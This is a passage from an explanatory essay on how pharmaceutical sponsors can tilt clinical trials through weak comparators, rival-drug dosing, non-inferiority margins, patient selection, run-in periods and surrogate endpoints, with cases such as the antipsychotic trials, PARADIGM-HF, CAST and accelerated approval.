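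All 12 published trials with a suboptimal control succeeded on their primary endpoint, compared with 78 of the 93 others (84%). A gap of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.208), and more than three-quarters of the 453 trials had no published results yet. Zhang and colleagues also cite a larger set of 387 trials from leading cancer journals, in which 33 of the 43 with a suboptimal control were positive (77%), compared with 177 of the other 344 (51%). That difference is unlikely to be chance. The two groups of trials may have differed in other ways, but the difference is in the expected direction, since a weak control should make success more likely.

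Neither Hilal's counts nor the Chinese count can show that companies choose worse comparators than other researchers would, because both cover trials meant to win approval, and companies run nearly all of those. The psychiatric trials Oostrom studied, in which companies did pick weaker comparators, are better evidence of this.

### When the standard of care moves

Sponsors can reasonably defend some of these choices by pointing out that the standard of care differs between countries and can change before a trial ends. Friends of Cancer Research's *Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2025) describes the problem at length. The paper came from a working group with members from the FDA, drug companies, universities and patient organisations.

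Large cancer trials usually recruit in many countries. The treatment an American doctor would give may not be approved elsewhere, or the local health system may not pay for it. Some treatments, such as those made from a patient's own immune cells, need hospitals with special equipment and training. A sponsor that insists on the American standard may therefore lose many of its trial sites, but a comparator available everywhere may be one that Americans no longer use.

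A comparator can also become outdated during a trial. When drugs aimed at a mutation called KRAS G12C became available for lung cancer, many eligible patients moved to them, and trials that offered chemotherapy to the control group had difficulty enrolling patients. Changing the comparator halfway is rarely practical, because the sponsor has to amend the protocol, ask patients for consent again and work out how to combine data from patients who had different control treatments.

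Friends of Cancer Research suggests planning for this from the start. A sponsor can let doctors choose among several acceptable treatments, use different control treatments in different regions, or add a separate group of patients if practice changes. It warns that each extra option complicates the statistical analysis and makes approval less certain. Thirteen of the paper's 19 authors work for drug companies, so its sympathy for sponsors is unsurprising. But it reports that regulators distrust a less active control treatment if it appears designed to exaggerate the new drug's benefit.

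The defence explains few of the cases that Hilal and colleagues found. In their follow-up, only three of the 31 suboptimal control groups were used because a treatment was easier to get outside the United States. They also did not blame sponsors for changes in the standard of care during a trial, because they judged each control group by the standard a year before enrolment began.

A sponsor's good excuse, though, doesn't much help the person deciding whether to rely on the result. Sintilimab, an immune therapy for lung cancer, did well in a trial against chemotherapy. In February 2022 the FDA's cancer advisers rejected its application, partly because American patients already had access to other immune therapies and the trial hadn't compared sintilimab with any of them.

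### Olanzapine against risperidone

The best-known study of how sponsors treat their rivals' drugs is about schizophrenia. By the late 1990s, several companies were selling "second-generation" antipsychotics and testing them against each other. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of such trials from journals and conferences. The maker of one of the drugs had fully or partly funded 32 of them, and 30 of those had an abstract.

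They then replaced the drugs' names in each abstract with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and the doses with an "x". Two doctors who didn't know who had paid for the trials each rated, on a six-point scale, which drug the abstract favoured. Of the 30 abstracts, 27 favoured the sponsor's drug. The doctors never disagreed about which drug an abstract favoured, and the proportion was about the same without the conference reports (19 of 21).

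The results also contradicted each other. In comparisons of olanzapine with risperidone, the drug whose maker paid for the trial tended to come out ahead. As in Oostrom's comparisons, sponsors' skill at picking good drugs can't explain this.

To look for an explanation, two of the researchers read the full reports, this time knowing who the sponsors were. Their clearest examples concern the dose of the rival:

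| Rival drug | Dose in some competitors' trials | Dose the evidence favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Risperidone | Up to 10 or 12 mg a day | 4 to 8 mg |
| Olanzapine | No more than 15 mg a day | 20 mg |
| Clozapine, in patients whom other drugs hadn't helped | Under 400 mg a day on average | Up to 600 or even 900 mg |

Olanzapine and clozapine may have looked weaker than they are because patients got too little of them. Patients on risperidone instead got too much. Above 8 mg, it causes more stiffness, tremor and similar side effects without further relief. The earliest of these trials began before anyone had established the best dose, but later sponsors could have known it. Risperidone's own maker used 2 to 6 mg in some of its trials, while its competitors consistently used higher doses. One ziprasidone trial even excluded the 4 mg dose of risperidone that many experts by then recommended.

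Newer evidence supports the complaint about risperidone more than the one about olanzapine. *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, a large pooled analysis, found that antipsychotics generally stop becoming more effective above the equivalent of 3 to 5 mg of risperidone a day, so patients on 12 mg were taking more than twice what they needed. But the effect of most of the drugs levelled off in the low to middle part of their recommended range. If olanzapine is among them, limiting it to 15 mg, in a range of 10 to 30 mg, may have reduced its effect only slightly.

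The speed at which doctors raise the dose can also affect the result. Patients have to start risperidone or clozapine at a low dose and build up, but they can take a full dose of olanzapine from the first day. If the build-up takes two weeks, a six-week trial gives the slower drug only four weeks at full dose. A longer trial would make the delay matter less. Raising the dose faster would shorten the delay but tends to cause side effects, so even an honest sponsor has to favour one drug a little.

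### How much the doses explain

Heres and colleagues described most of the problems as subtle and saw no sign that sponsors had set out to mislead anyone. They stressed that they couldn't prove that any of the doses had changed a result. Proving that would require repeating a trial with the suspected flaw removed.

There is also a rival explanation, which a letter to the same journal, *Comparing Antipsychotic Efficacy*, puts well. In one trial by olanzapine's maker, olanzapine and risperidone did not differ on 21 of 25 measures of efficacy, yet the abstract stressed olanzapine's superiority. In a trial by risperidone's maker there was no difference on 33 of 37 measures, including the primary endpoints, and the abstract stressed risperidone's. These two trials largely agree with each other, and most of the contradiction comes from their abstracts. Since the blinded doctors saw only abstracts,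 the figure of 27 out of 30 combines the effects of design with the effects of selective writing, and nobody can say how much each contributed. (The letter also complains about the doses in a large independent trial, so paying for trials publicly doesn't settle the matter of dose.)

Heres and colleagues proposed a simple remedy for the dosing problem, which is to ask the rival drug's maker what dose and schedule it would recommend. The maker knows the drug best and has a strong incentive for it to perform well. Independent experts could make the recommendation instead, if the published report named them.

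Jain, Zauderer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the study of control arms in randomized clinical trials*, give a reason not to assume that an unusual dose in the control group favours the new drug. They took control groups from a database of cancer treatments and checked whether each had used an established version of its treatment, meaning one that had succeeded as the experimental treatment in a phase III trial more than a year earlier. By that test, 64% of control groups had a non-standard dose, schedule or route. But new treatments succeeded 42% of the time against these groups and 45% of the time against standard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

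So departing from the standard dose doesn't generally help the new drug. Doctors may do so for good reasons, such as making a treatment easier to tolerate. But Jain and colleagues didn't separate doses that were too low from other changes, so their result can't rule out that underdosing by a sponsor helps.

### Pfizer's antifungal trials

Some cases are much less subtle. In *Problems in the design and reporting of trials of antifungal agents*, Johansen and Gøtzsche (1999) set out to pool trials comparing Pfizer's antifungal drug fluconazole with an older one, amphotericin B. The patients had cancer and too few of the white blood cells that fight infection, which made fungal infections very dangerous for them.

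The body absorbs amphotericin B poorly from the gut, so doctors normally give it intravenously. Researchers gave it this way in four of the five trials that compared it with a placebo. But in the trials that compared it with fluconazole, 79% of the patients were in comparisons that used the oral form, which was not an established treatment.

Three large trials, with 43% of all the patients, also included a third group on nystatin, a related drug that doctors already regarded as ineffective for these patients. The published reports merged the nystatin and amphotericin B groups into one "polyene" group. Suppose, for illustration, that amphotericin B protects 80% of patients and nystatin 60%. If the groups are equal in size, the merged group's rate is 70%, and a new drug that protects 75% appears to beat the older drugs although it is worse than amphotericin B.

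Separate results would have solved this, but Johansen and Gøtzsche couldn't get them from the investigators or from Pfizer. Of the 11 investigators who replied, two said the manufacturer had the data, and two had lost access when they changed jobs. An earlier report by Johansen and Gøtzsche, *A meta-analysis that wasn't because of inappropriate trial design and reporting*, had refused to pool the trials at all. It also noted that seven of the nine articles thanked Pfizer for its support.

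In a 1999 pooled analysis of 13 trials, fluconazole and amphotericin B had similar effects. In three other trials, nystatin did no better than a placebo. Most of the amphotericin B was given by mouth, so a doctor still couldn't tell how fluconazole would compare with the usual treatment.

Pfizer's next antifungal was voriconazole. *Flaws in design, analysis and interpretation of Pfizer's antifungal trials of voriconazole* (Jørgensen, Johansen and Gøtzsche, 2006) criticises a trial that compared it with a form of amphotericin B known to cause reactions during infusion and to damage the kidneys. Doctors can reduce both problems by giving other medicines beforehand and extra fluid and salts, but the protocol required neither precaution. Treatment was planned to last 84 days, but patients stayed on amphotericin B for an average of 10 days, compared with 77 for voriconazole.

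Part of that gap may reflect a real drawback of amphotericin B, but the trial can't show how much. Jørgensen and colleagues selected a sample of 18 later articles that repeated the trial's main conclusions, and none of them criticised its design.

A sponsor can also set different rules for handling side effects in the two groups. *Sacituzumab govitecan in metastatic triple negative breast cancer (TNBC)* describes such a case in the ASCENT trial, which compared that drug with chemotherapy. Both treatments can cause a fever with a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. After a first episode, the protocol prescribed a medicine that restores white cells for patients on the new drug and did not advise lowering their dose. Patients on chemotherapy had their dose cut, and the protocol did not require the medicine. A reader could not learn of this difference from the starting doses in a published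 report.

### Trials in which a draw is enough

A sponsor doesn't always need a trial to show that its drug is better than the comparator. Rochon and colleagues (1994), in *A study of manufacturer-supported trials of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, reviewed 56 arthritis trials linked to a manufacturer and published between 1987 and 1990. The reviewers extracted the results without knowing which drug was the manufacturer's. The manufacturer's drug was reported as superior to its comparator in 16 trials, comparable in 40, and worse in none.

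Safety claims also favored the manufacturer's drug. Twenty-two trials reported that one drug was less toxic, and in 19 of those it was the manufacturer's. The data justified the claim in only 12 of the 22. Rochon and colleagues found only nine articles without a link to a manufacturer, too few to compare with the rest.

Anti-inflammatory drugs may well be about equally effective, so 40 ties are believable. But "comparable" can also mean that a trial was too small to find a difference. The comparison of suzetrigine with the opioid raised the same doubt. A non-inferiority trial is supposed to remove this doubt by fixing a margin in advance for how much less effective the new drug can be. The design makes sense when the drug has another advantage, such as fewer side effects or a lower price, that could make up for a small loss of efficacy.

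Suppose a sponsor sets a margin of 10 percentage points, then gives a new antibiotic to 400 patients and the usual one to another 400. The usual drug cures 80% and the new one cures 78%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.6 points worse to 3.6 points better. The European Medicines Agency's guideline on margins requires the whole interval to be on the acceptable side of the margin, so the new drug passes because 7.6 is less than 10.

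With a margin of 5 points, the drug would fail on the same data. If the cure rates stayed the same, the sponsor would need more than 1,400 patients per group to pass. A wide margin therefore saves the sponsor a lot of money, but it also allows a drug to pass when it may cure several fewer people in every hundred.

Under the guideline, sponsors should justify the margin on clinical and statistical grounds, but it contains no rule that fits every case. The agency has drafted a replacement, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), and took comments on it until the end of May 2026.

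Some trials have set very generous margins for equivalence. Heres and colleagues describe two in which ziprasidone would count as equivalent to its rival if it kept just over 60% of the rival's effect. If the rival lowered a symptom score by 20 points, ziprasidone would have to be shown to lower it by little more than 12. One of these was the trial that excluded the 4 mg dose of risperidone. The two choices reinforce each other, because a rival at the wrong dose has less effect, and the new drug then has to match only part of that effect.

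Running a trial carelessly can also help its sponsor. If patients in both groups forget their tablets, the groups' results move closer together. This makes it easier to show that the sponsor's drug is not much worse than the other treatment, although it also makes it harder to show that the drug is better.

A drug can fail a trial's main test and still get a favorable published conclusion. In another voriconazole trial that Jørgensen and colleagues examined, the drug missed its non-inferiority margin, and under the planned analysis it was significantly worse than amphotericin B. The abstract still called voriconazole "a suitable alternative". FDA staff pointed out these results in a letter to the journal.

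In Flacco's data, which include some equivalence trials, 55 of industry's 57 results were favourable, compared with 20 of 28 for other funders. Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016) replied in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials* with their own collection of 175 comparisons. The new treatment was superior or non-inferior in 145 (83%), and the source of funding made no important difference. Their trials dated from 1993 to 2009 and Flacco's from 2011, so industry's advantage could be recent, but Soonawala and colleagues saw no clear trend towards such an advantage in their data.

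Their figures suggest that non-inferiority trials tend to produce favorable results no matter who runs them. By comparison, they cite studies in which new treatments proved superior in 68% to 74% of trials across medicine, and in only 25% to 45% of cancer trials. Many of the non-inferiority results are probably correct, since researchers tend to use the design for drugs they already expect to be about as good as the old ones. But a sponsor free to choose between a non-inferiority trial and a superiority trial can pick the one its drug is more likely to pass, even when patients would rather know which drug is better.

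## Which patients are enrolled

A sponsor that picks a fair comparator and dose still has to decide who may take part. Entry rules can improve a drug's results without anyone misreporting them. If a trial turns away people with weak kidneys, fewer of its patients will develop kidney trouble, and the published rate will be correct for the people who took part.

### Who gets left out

Trials often turn away older people and people with several illnesses. *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions*, a systematic review, cites a count of 4,341 trials in leading medical journals, 29% of which set an upper age limit, rarely with an explicit reason. In another set of 319 trials, under way in 2014 and covering ten common conditions, 79% excluded patients with common additional illnesses. Readers of a published trial can't always tell who was excluded. In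 56% of 255 cancer trials, the entry criteria in the paper differed from those in the protocol, and nearly all the differences made the patients sound more varied than they were.

*Underrepresentation of Elderly People in Randomised Controlled Trials* compares trials of four widely prescribed drugs with the French patients who take them. Only 2% of the trial reports had as large a share of people aged 75 or over as the treated population did. Trial patients are also healthier. *Comparison of Clinical Characteristics Between Clinical Trial Participants and Nonparticipants* reports heart disease in 27% of cancer trial participants and 37% of nonparticipants, and kidney impairment in 10% and 17%.

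These counts aren't evidence against sponsors in particular, since the sponsored trials in Oostrom's data had, if anything, slightly older patients.

Leaving out the sickest patients can even make a drug look less useful than it is. A drug that halves the death rate saves 50 lives per 1,000 patients if 10% would otherwise die, but only 5 if 1% would. A trial of fairly healthy people may therefore understate how many lives the drug would save among frail patients, and miss the side effects they would suffer.

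### The case for choosing patients

Regulators accept a good deal of patient selection and sometimes encourage it. The FDA's guidance for companies, *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019), describes "enrichment" as using patients' characteristics to choose a group in which a real drug effect is easier to detect.

One kind of enrichment is to enroll patients who are likely to have the event that the drug is meant to prevent. The heart drug enalapril was first tested this way, in people so ill that 44% of the placebo group died within six months. That trial needed only 253 patients to show that enalapril saved lives, while later trials in less ill patients needed 2,000 to 4,000.

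Sponsors also select patients who are likely to respond to the drug. Trastuzumab attacks breast cancers with high levels of the protein HER2, which make up about a quarter of breast cancers. Among women whose high-HER2 cancer had spread, it extended median survival by about five months. In an unselected group the gain would have been under two months, which might not have justified the drug's damage to the heart. Selecting patients made it possible to get a useful drug approved, and it spared other women a toxic treatment that wouldn't have helped them.

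The FDA worries mainly about whether the results of enrichment apply to other patients. The results can mislead when doctors apply them to people the entry rules would have excluded. With trastuzumab, doctors can avoid this by testing the tumour for HER2 before prescribing.

Suppose a drug helps 40% of patients with some marker and 10% of everyone else, where "helps" means that they improve and would not have improved on a placebo. If a share *s* of the people who take the drug have the marker, the average benefit is:

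*40% × s + 10% × (1 − s)*

| Share of patients with the marker | Patients helped, on average | Trial size needed, compared with a trial of marker patients only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 1 |
| 75% | 32.5% | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 25% | 2.6 times |
| 25% | 17.5% | 5.2 times |
| 10% | 13% | 9.5 times |

The last column uses the rule that detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients. If a quarter of patients have the marker, a trial of all patients must be about five times as large as a trial of the marker group alone, so the sponsor has a good reason to enrol only that group. But if doctors then prescribe the drug to all patients, it will help 17.5% of them, less than half the rate found in the trial.

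### Patients who have already tried one of the drugs

Entry rules about past treatment can favour one side of a comparison more directly. The FDA gives an example in which an existing drug works for 80% of patients and a new one for 90%. A trial would need about 600 patients to show that difference. If the sponsor enrols only people for whom the existing drug has failed, it needs far fewer, because hardly any of them will respond to that drug and perhaps half will respond to the new one.

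So a gap of 10 percentage points among all patients becomes a gap of almost 50 in the trial. The larger figure is the right one for a doctor whose patient has just not responded to the old drug, but it would badly mislead a doctor choosing a first treatment. The FDA also wants such trials to randomise patients between the new drug and the old one, since some people respond to the old drug the second time.

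A sponsor can get a similar advantage by excluding people who have failed on its own drug. Take two equally good drugs, each of which works for 80% of patients, and suppose that failing on one tells nothing about the other. If past response predicts future response perfectly, removing the sponsor's failures leaves a group in which its drug works for everyone and the rival still works for 80%. Real predictions are much weaker, but the bias runs in the same direction. (Heres and colleagues listed entry criteria among the possible sources of bias in their antipsychotic trials.)

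### Run-in periods

In a trial with a run-in period, everyone first takes the same tablets, which may be placebos, for some weeks. Researchers then drop some of the patients and randomise the rest. In the Physicians' Health Study, researchers dropped about a third of the doctors after 18 weeks, those who reported not taking the tablets properly.

Other trials give everyone the real drug and continue only with patients who respond. In a "randomised withdrawal" study, these patients are then randomly assigned to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. The FDA describes one such study of sodium oxybate, a treatment for cataplexy (sudden attacks of muscle weakness), in 55 people who had taken it for 7 to 44 months. Over two weeks, the median number of attacks rose by 21 in those who switched to placebo and did not change in the others. This is strong evidence that the drug was working for these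 patients, but it doesn't show how likely a new patient is to do well on it long term.

Run-ins can also hide harm, because the final comparison leaves out whatever happened before randomisation. In two large trials of carvedilol for heart failure, some patients couldn't tolerate the drug during the run-in, and some of them died. The FDA considers the benefit found in the trials real, but says that carvedilol looked better tolerated than it would be in people just starting it. CAST II, a trial of a drug for irregular heartbeats, randomised patients during the screening phase as well. Far more of them died on the drug than on placebo in that phase, and the trial ended early.

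### PARADIGM-HF

The heart failure trial PARADIGM-HF set off a long public argument about run-ins. Novartis funded the trial, which compared sacubitril/valsartan with enalapril, by then a standard treatment. Sacubitril/valsartan combines a new drug, sacubitril, with an older one, valsartan. *Angiotensin–Neprilysin Inhibition versus Enalapril in Heart Failure* (McMurray, Packer and colleagues, 2014) reports that an executive committee designed the trial together with Novartis.

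The filtering began before the run-in. Patients had to have been on a stable dose of enalapril or a similar drug for at least four weeks, and anyone who'd had unacceptable side effects from such drugs was out. Then came two stages:

| Stage | Patients who started | Patients who left |
|---|---|---|
| Enalapril, for about 2 weeks | 10,513 | 1,102 |
| Sacubitril/valsartan, for 4 to 6 weeks | 9,419 | 977 |
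| Randomisation | 8,442 | |

Eight more patients entered the run-in but skipped the enalapril stage, bringing the total to 10,521. Of these, 2,079 (20%) never reached randomisation. About 1,260 left because of side effects or abnormal test results, and 96 died. The investigators later excluded 43 of the randomised patients, mostly because of serious violations at four trial sites, and analysed the remaining 8,399.

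Over a median of 27 months, 21.8% of patients on sacubitril/valsartan died of cardiovascular causes or were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 26.5% on enalapril. The hazard ratio was 0.80, meaning the rate of these events was about a fifth lower on the new drug.

Vinay Prasad, who also worked on the counts of weak control groups in cancer trials, criticized the design in NEJM's *Let's Take a Close Look at PARADIGM-HF* (2014). He argued that, because of the run-in, the trial tested whether people who had already taken and tolerated both drugs should stay on sacubitril/valsartan or go back to enalapril, while doctors need to know which drug to start. Because everyone had just spent weeks on sacubitril/valsartan, any harm from stopping it would also count against enalapril.

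The trial's two leaders, Milton Packer and John McMurray, replied in NEJM's *Perspectives on PARADIGM-HF* (2014). They said that a run-in copies ordinary practice, since doctors start a drug and continue it only if the patient tolerates it. Packer added that the FDA had strongly supported the double run-in. McMurray said that regulators needed to know that the enalapril group was getting a dose proven to save lives, which many patients in ordinary care don't get. This is a good point, because the run-in protected the rival drug from the underdosing seen in some antipsychotic trials. The enalapril group averaged 18.9 mg a day, slightly more than in the trials that had established the drug.

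Prasad is right that the trial answers a narrower question than "which drug should I start?" But it comes close to answering a common one, which is whether a patient who is doing all right on enalapril should switch. Withdrawal probably doesn't explain much of the result. Based on McMurray and colleagues' numbers, about 1.5 percentage points more patients on the new drug were still being followed without an event at six months, and 2.5 points more at one year. Brief harm from stopping the drug wouldn't keep widening the gap.

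The run-in made both drugs look easier to take. After randomisation, 10.7% of patients taking sacubitril/valsartan stopped because of side effects, but 5.8% of those who started it in the run-in had already left for that reason. Combining the two stages gives roughly 15% for sacubitril/valsartan and about 17% for enalapril, so the run-in doesn't seem to have favoured the sponsor's drug.

### Putting the dropouts back

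Desai, Solomon and colleagues (2016), in *Factors associated with noncompletion during the run-in period before randomization*, tried to estimate what the trial would have found without the run-in period. They belonged to the trial's own team, and two were Novartis employees. The patients who dropped out tended to have lower blood pressure, worse kidney function and more advanced heart failure, so the researchers gave extra weight to randomised patients who resembled them. The hazard ratio stayed at 0.80, according to ReachMD's *Literature*, a summary of the paper.

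That is less reassuring than it sounds, because reweighting can correct only for traits that somebody recorded, and the randomised patients differed from the dropouts in the most relevant trait, having managed to take both drugs. A second, more informative calculation put the dropouts back in and assumed that the choice of drug made no difference to them. The hazard ratio rose to 0.84, with a confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.91. The benefit therefore shrank by about a fifth but remained clear, and it would shrink further only if the dropouts had been harmed.

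Other trials suggest the same thing. *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* (Murphy, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2022) compared 66 trials of heart and circulation drugs that had a run-in with 111 that didn't, matched by treatment and type of patient. In the main comparison, the drugs cut cardiovascular events by 17% in trials with a run-in and by 12% in the others. The ratio of the two relative risks was 0.95, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.01, which includes 1, so the difference could be chance.

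Murphy and colleagues concluded that run-ins were not associated with a difference in effect. It would be safer to conclude that they were not associated with a large difference, since the interval includes both no exaggeration and a modest one. Their result also concerns run-ins that check whether patients take and tolerate the tablets, so we can infer little from it about trials that keep only responders. *Run‐in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia* found higher efficacy in trials with a run-in. But only six of its trials lacked one, and most of those tested newer drugs in outpatients, so other differences could explain the result.

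### From the trial to the clinic

The American College of Cardiology's *Sacubitril/Valsartan Combination Drug* (2017) repeats an estimate that switching eligible American patients to the new drug might prevent more than 28,000 deaths. The estimate depends on these patients tolerating the drug and benefiting from it as trial patients did. That assumption has support for some groups, such as patients over 75. Those who met the entry criteria seem to have done as well on the drug as younger patients, which suggests that age alone is a poor reason to doubt the result.

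The review had limited data on patients taking low doses of enalapril-type drugs and those who had never taken them, and none yet on patients in hospital or with the most advanced disease. A later trial, LIFE, enrolled people with advanced heart failure, a group largely missing from PARADIGM-HF. Relias Media's *Predicting the Tolerability of Sacubitril/Valsartan in Advanced Heart Failure* reports that the drug was no better than valsartan alone at lowering a blood marker of strain on the heart. LIFE also used a different comparator from PARADIGM-HF, so the difference in patients may not fully explain the disappointing result. The trial was too small to show whether the drug affected survival.

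## Which outcomes are measured

LIFE used a blood marker to assess sacubitril/valsartan, although people with heart failure care more about living longer and staying out of hospital. A marker that stands in for such outcomes is called a surrogate endpoint. Trials often use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes, and tumour size as a surrogate for survival. Suzetrigine's trials didn't need a surrogate, because patients could report their pain directly.

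Measuring a surrogate, such as blood pressure instead of strokes, makes a trial faster and smaller. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 points and, as a result, cuts the five-year risk of a stroke from 4% to 3%. With typical variation between patients, a trial with about 140 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in blood pressure, perhaps within two months. To have the same chance of detecting the fall in strokes, it would need about 5,300 people per group and five years. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their primary endpoint, depending on the disease and how strictly one defines a surrogate.

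Sponsors have another reason to prefer surrogate endpoints. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* cites a review of 324 heart trials, in which those with a surrogate as the primary endpoint were more likely to report a benefit. This may simply be because drugs change markers more easily than they prevent deaths, but a sponsor that wants a positive trial can take advantage of it by choosing a surrogate.

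### When a surrogate is valid

A surrogate can be correlated with the real outcome and still fail to predict a drug's effect on it. Suppose patients whose tumours shrink live for 24 months on average, and all others for 12. An old drug shrinks tumours in 20% of patients, so average survival is 14.4 months. A new drug shrinks them in 40%, which raises average survival to 16.8 months if the shrinking itself prolongs life.

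But perhaps the old drug's responders had slow-growing cancers and would have lived for 24 months anyway. The new drug then shrinks tumours in another 20% of patients, who still die after 12 months, so average survival stays at 14.4 months. Patients on the new drug whose tumours shrank live longer on average than the rest (18 months against 12), even though the additional shrinkage doesn't lengthen anyone's life.

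Researchers therefore look for a second correlation, across trials instead of across patients. They treat each trial as one data point and fit a line:

*effect on the real outcome = a + b × effect on the surrogate + error*

If the points lie close to a rising line, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. The line also gives the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts any benefit. Blood pressure does well on this test. Manyara and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 123 trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger falls in blood pressure went with larger falls in strokes, heart failure and deaths. But the relationship differed somewhat between types of drug, so it may not hold for a new kind of treatment.

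Many surrogates predict how patients will fare but not how much a treatment will help them. Among women who have drug treatment for breast cancer before surgery, those with no cancer left in the removed tissue live longer. But according to *Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer*, a treatment's effect on this measure accounted for only 9% of its effect on long-term outcome. (Passing tests is a similarly imperfect stand-in for correct software.) A review that Manyara and colleagues cite found a strong trial-level correlation with survival for only 23% of the surrogates used in cancer trials, and a weak one for 52%.

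Emory University's *More evidence needed* describes a study of 37 surrogates that the FDA lists as possible endpoints for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, the researchers found no published pooled analysis of trials linking the surrogate to an outcome that patients would notice.

A surrogate can also fail because the drug has other effects that the surrogate doesn't measure. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure but damage the liver, and blood pressure readings would show only the benefit. *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development* lists such effects among several reasons surrogates fail. Another is that the marker plays no part in causing the disease.

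### CAST

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who survive a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and doctors prescribed the drugs widely because they believed this would also prevent sudden deaths.

Drug companies helped to make suppressing extra heartbeats the accepted measure of success. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, retells the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of a conference that the FDA and the companies organised together. The conference was meant to settle whether trials of these drugs had to count deaths or could count extra beats. Most speakers favoured counting beats. The cardiologist who led the panel had company support and repeatedly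 headed off discussion of whether suppression saved lives. The FDA accepted the panel's conclusion, although several of its own staff acknowledged that suppression didn't guarantee a benefit. The account is Holman's reconstruction, and Leefmann assumes for the sake of argument that it is correct.

A public agency, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), eventually paid for a trial that counted deaths. The trial, called the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), began enrolling in 1987. Its patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

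The trial had a run-in period in which patients tried the drugs openly. NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* reports that researchers randomised only those who tolerated a drug that cut their extra beats by at least 80% and their short bursts of rapid beats by at least 90%. By the end of March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits had qualified. Half then took the drug that had reduced their extra beats, and half took a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in every patient randomised, which gave the drugs about the best possible chance.

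Researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989, after patients had taken them for an average of ten months. *Preliminary report* (1989) put the deaths at 56 of 730 patients on the drugs and 22 of 725 on placebo. The final count, summarised in Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), was slightly higher:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
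|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs therefore killed roughly one patient in every 21 who took them. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heartbeats, which doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent. The investigators couldn't say why. They went on testing a third drug, moricizine, in CAST II, which ended early after the deaths in its screening phase. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the trial was also stopped because moricizine was unlikely to have a long-term benefit.

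An earlier British trial had given warning of the danger. In 1980, researchers gave a similar drug, lorcainide, to 48 patients with a suspected heart attack and a placebo to 47. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, nine patients on lorcainide had died and one on placebo. Severe irregular heartbeats had become rarer on lorcainide, but the researchers could look for them only in patients who were still alive and in the study. They attributed the deaths to chance. The drug's development ended for commercial reasons, and the researchers didn't publish the trial until 1993, four years after CAST had shown the danger.

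### Viral load in HIV

Some surrogates work very well. *Need for better reporting of trials with surrogate endpoints* (Ciani, Manyara and Taylor, 2022) lists viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, among those that regulators accept. HIV causes AIDS, and the drugs work by stopping the virus from multiplying, so the link between viral load and the disease is direct and well understood. Trials that measured illness and death also supported its use. In an American trial of 1,156 patients published in 1997, adding the drug indinavir to two older drugs lowered viral load further and cut the share of patients who developed AIDS or died from 11% to 6%.

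An earlier HIV surrogate, the count of the CD4 immune cells that the virus destroys, worked less well. In the Concorde trial of the early 1990s, people who started the drug zidovudine before they had symptoms kept higher CD4 counts than those who waited, but after three years they were no more likely to be alive. CD4 counts predict quite well which patients will fall ill, but they predicted poorly whether early zidovudine would help.

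### Accelerated approval

The AIDS epidemic also gave surrogates a special place in American drug law. People were dying while companies ran long trials, so in 1992 the FDA created a faster route, called accelerated approval, for serious conditions with few good treatments. The FDA may approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must then test for that benefit in a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

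*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review published by ICER, counts 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. Half had become full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years. Most of the recent ones are for cancer drugs, and three studies show how those turned out.

The first, by Liu and colleagues, covered 46 cancer approvals that were at least five years old. The ASCO Post's *Fewer than half of accelerated approval drugs demonstrated benefit within 5 years* reports that 43% had shown longer survival or better quality of life in a confirmatory trial by then. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) adds that companies or the FDA had withdrawn 22%, and that 15% still had trials running after a median of 6.3 years.

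In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) looked at 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020 and counted only survival. They found evidence of longer survival for 27 (30%) and evidence against it for 30. For the other 33, the effect on survival was unknown, often because the trials had no control group or hadn't run long enough. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 confirmatory trials, of which 34 showed an effect on survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

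So between a third and a half of these approvals have a proven benefit that patients would notice. The rest are for drugs that either don't work or haven't been properly tested. Full approval isn't proof that a drug works. Of the 51 drug uses in Naci's data that the FDA moved to full approval, 25 had evidence of longer survival, and the FDA converted the other 26 based on surrogates.

### Progression-free survival

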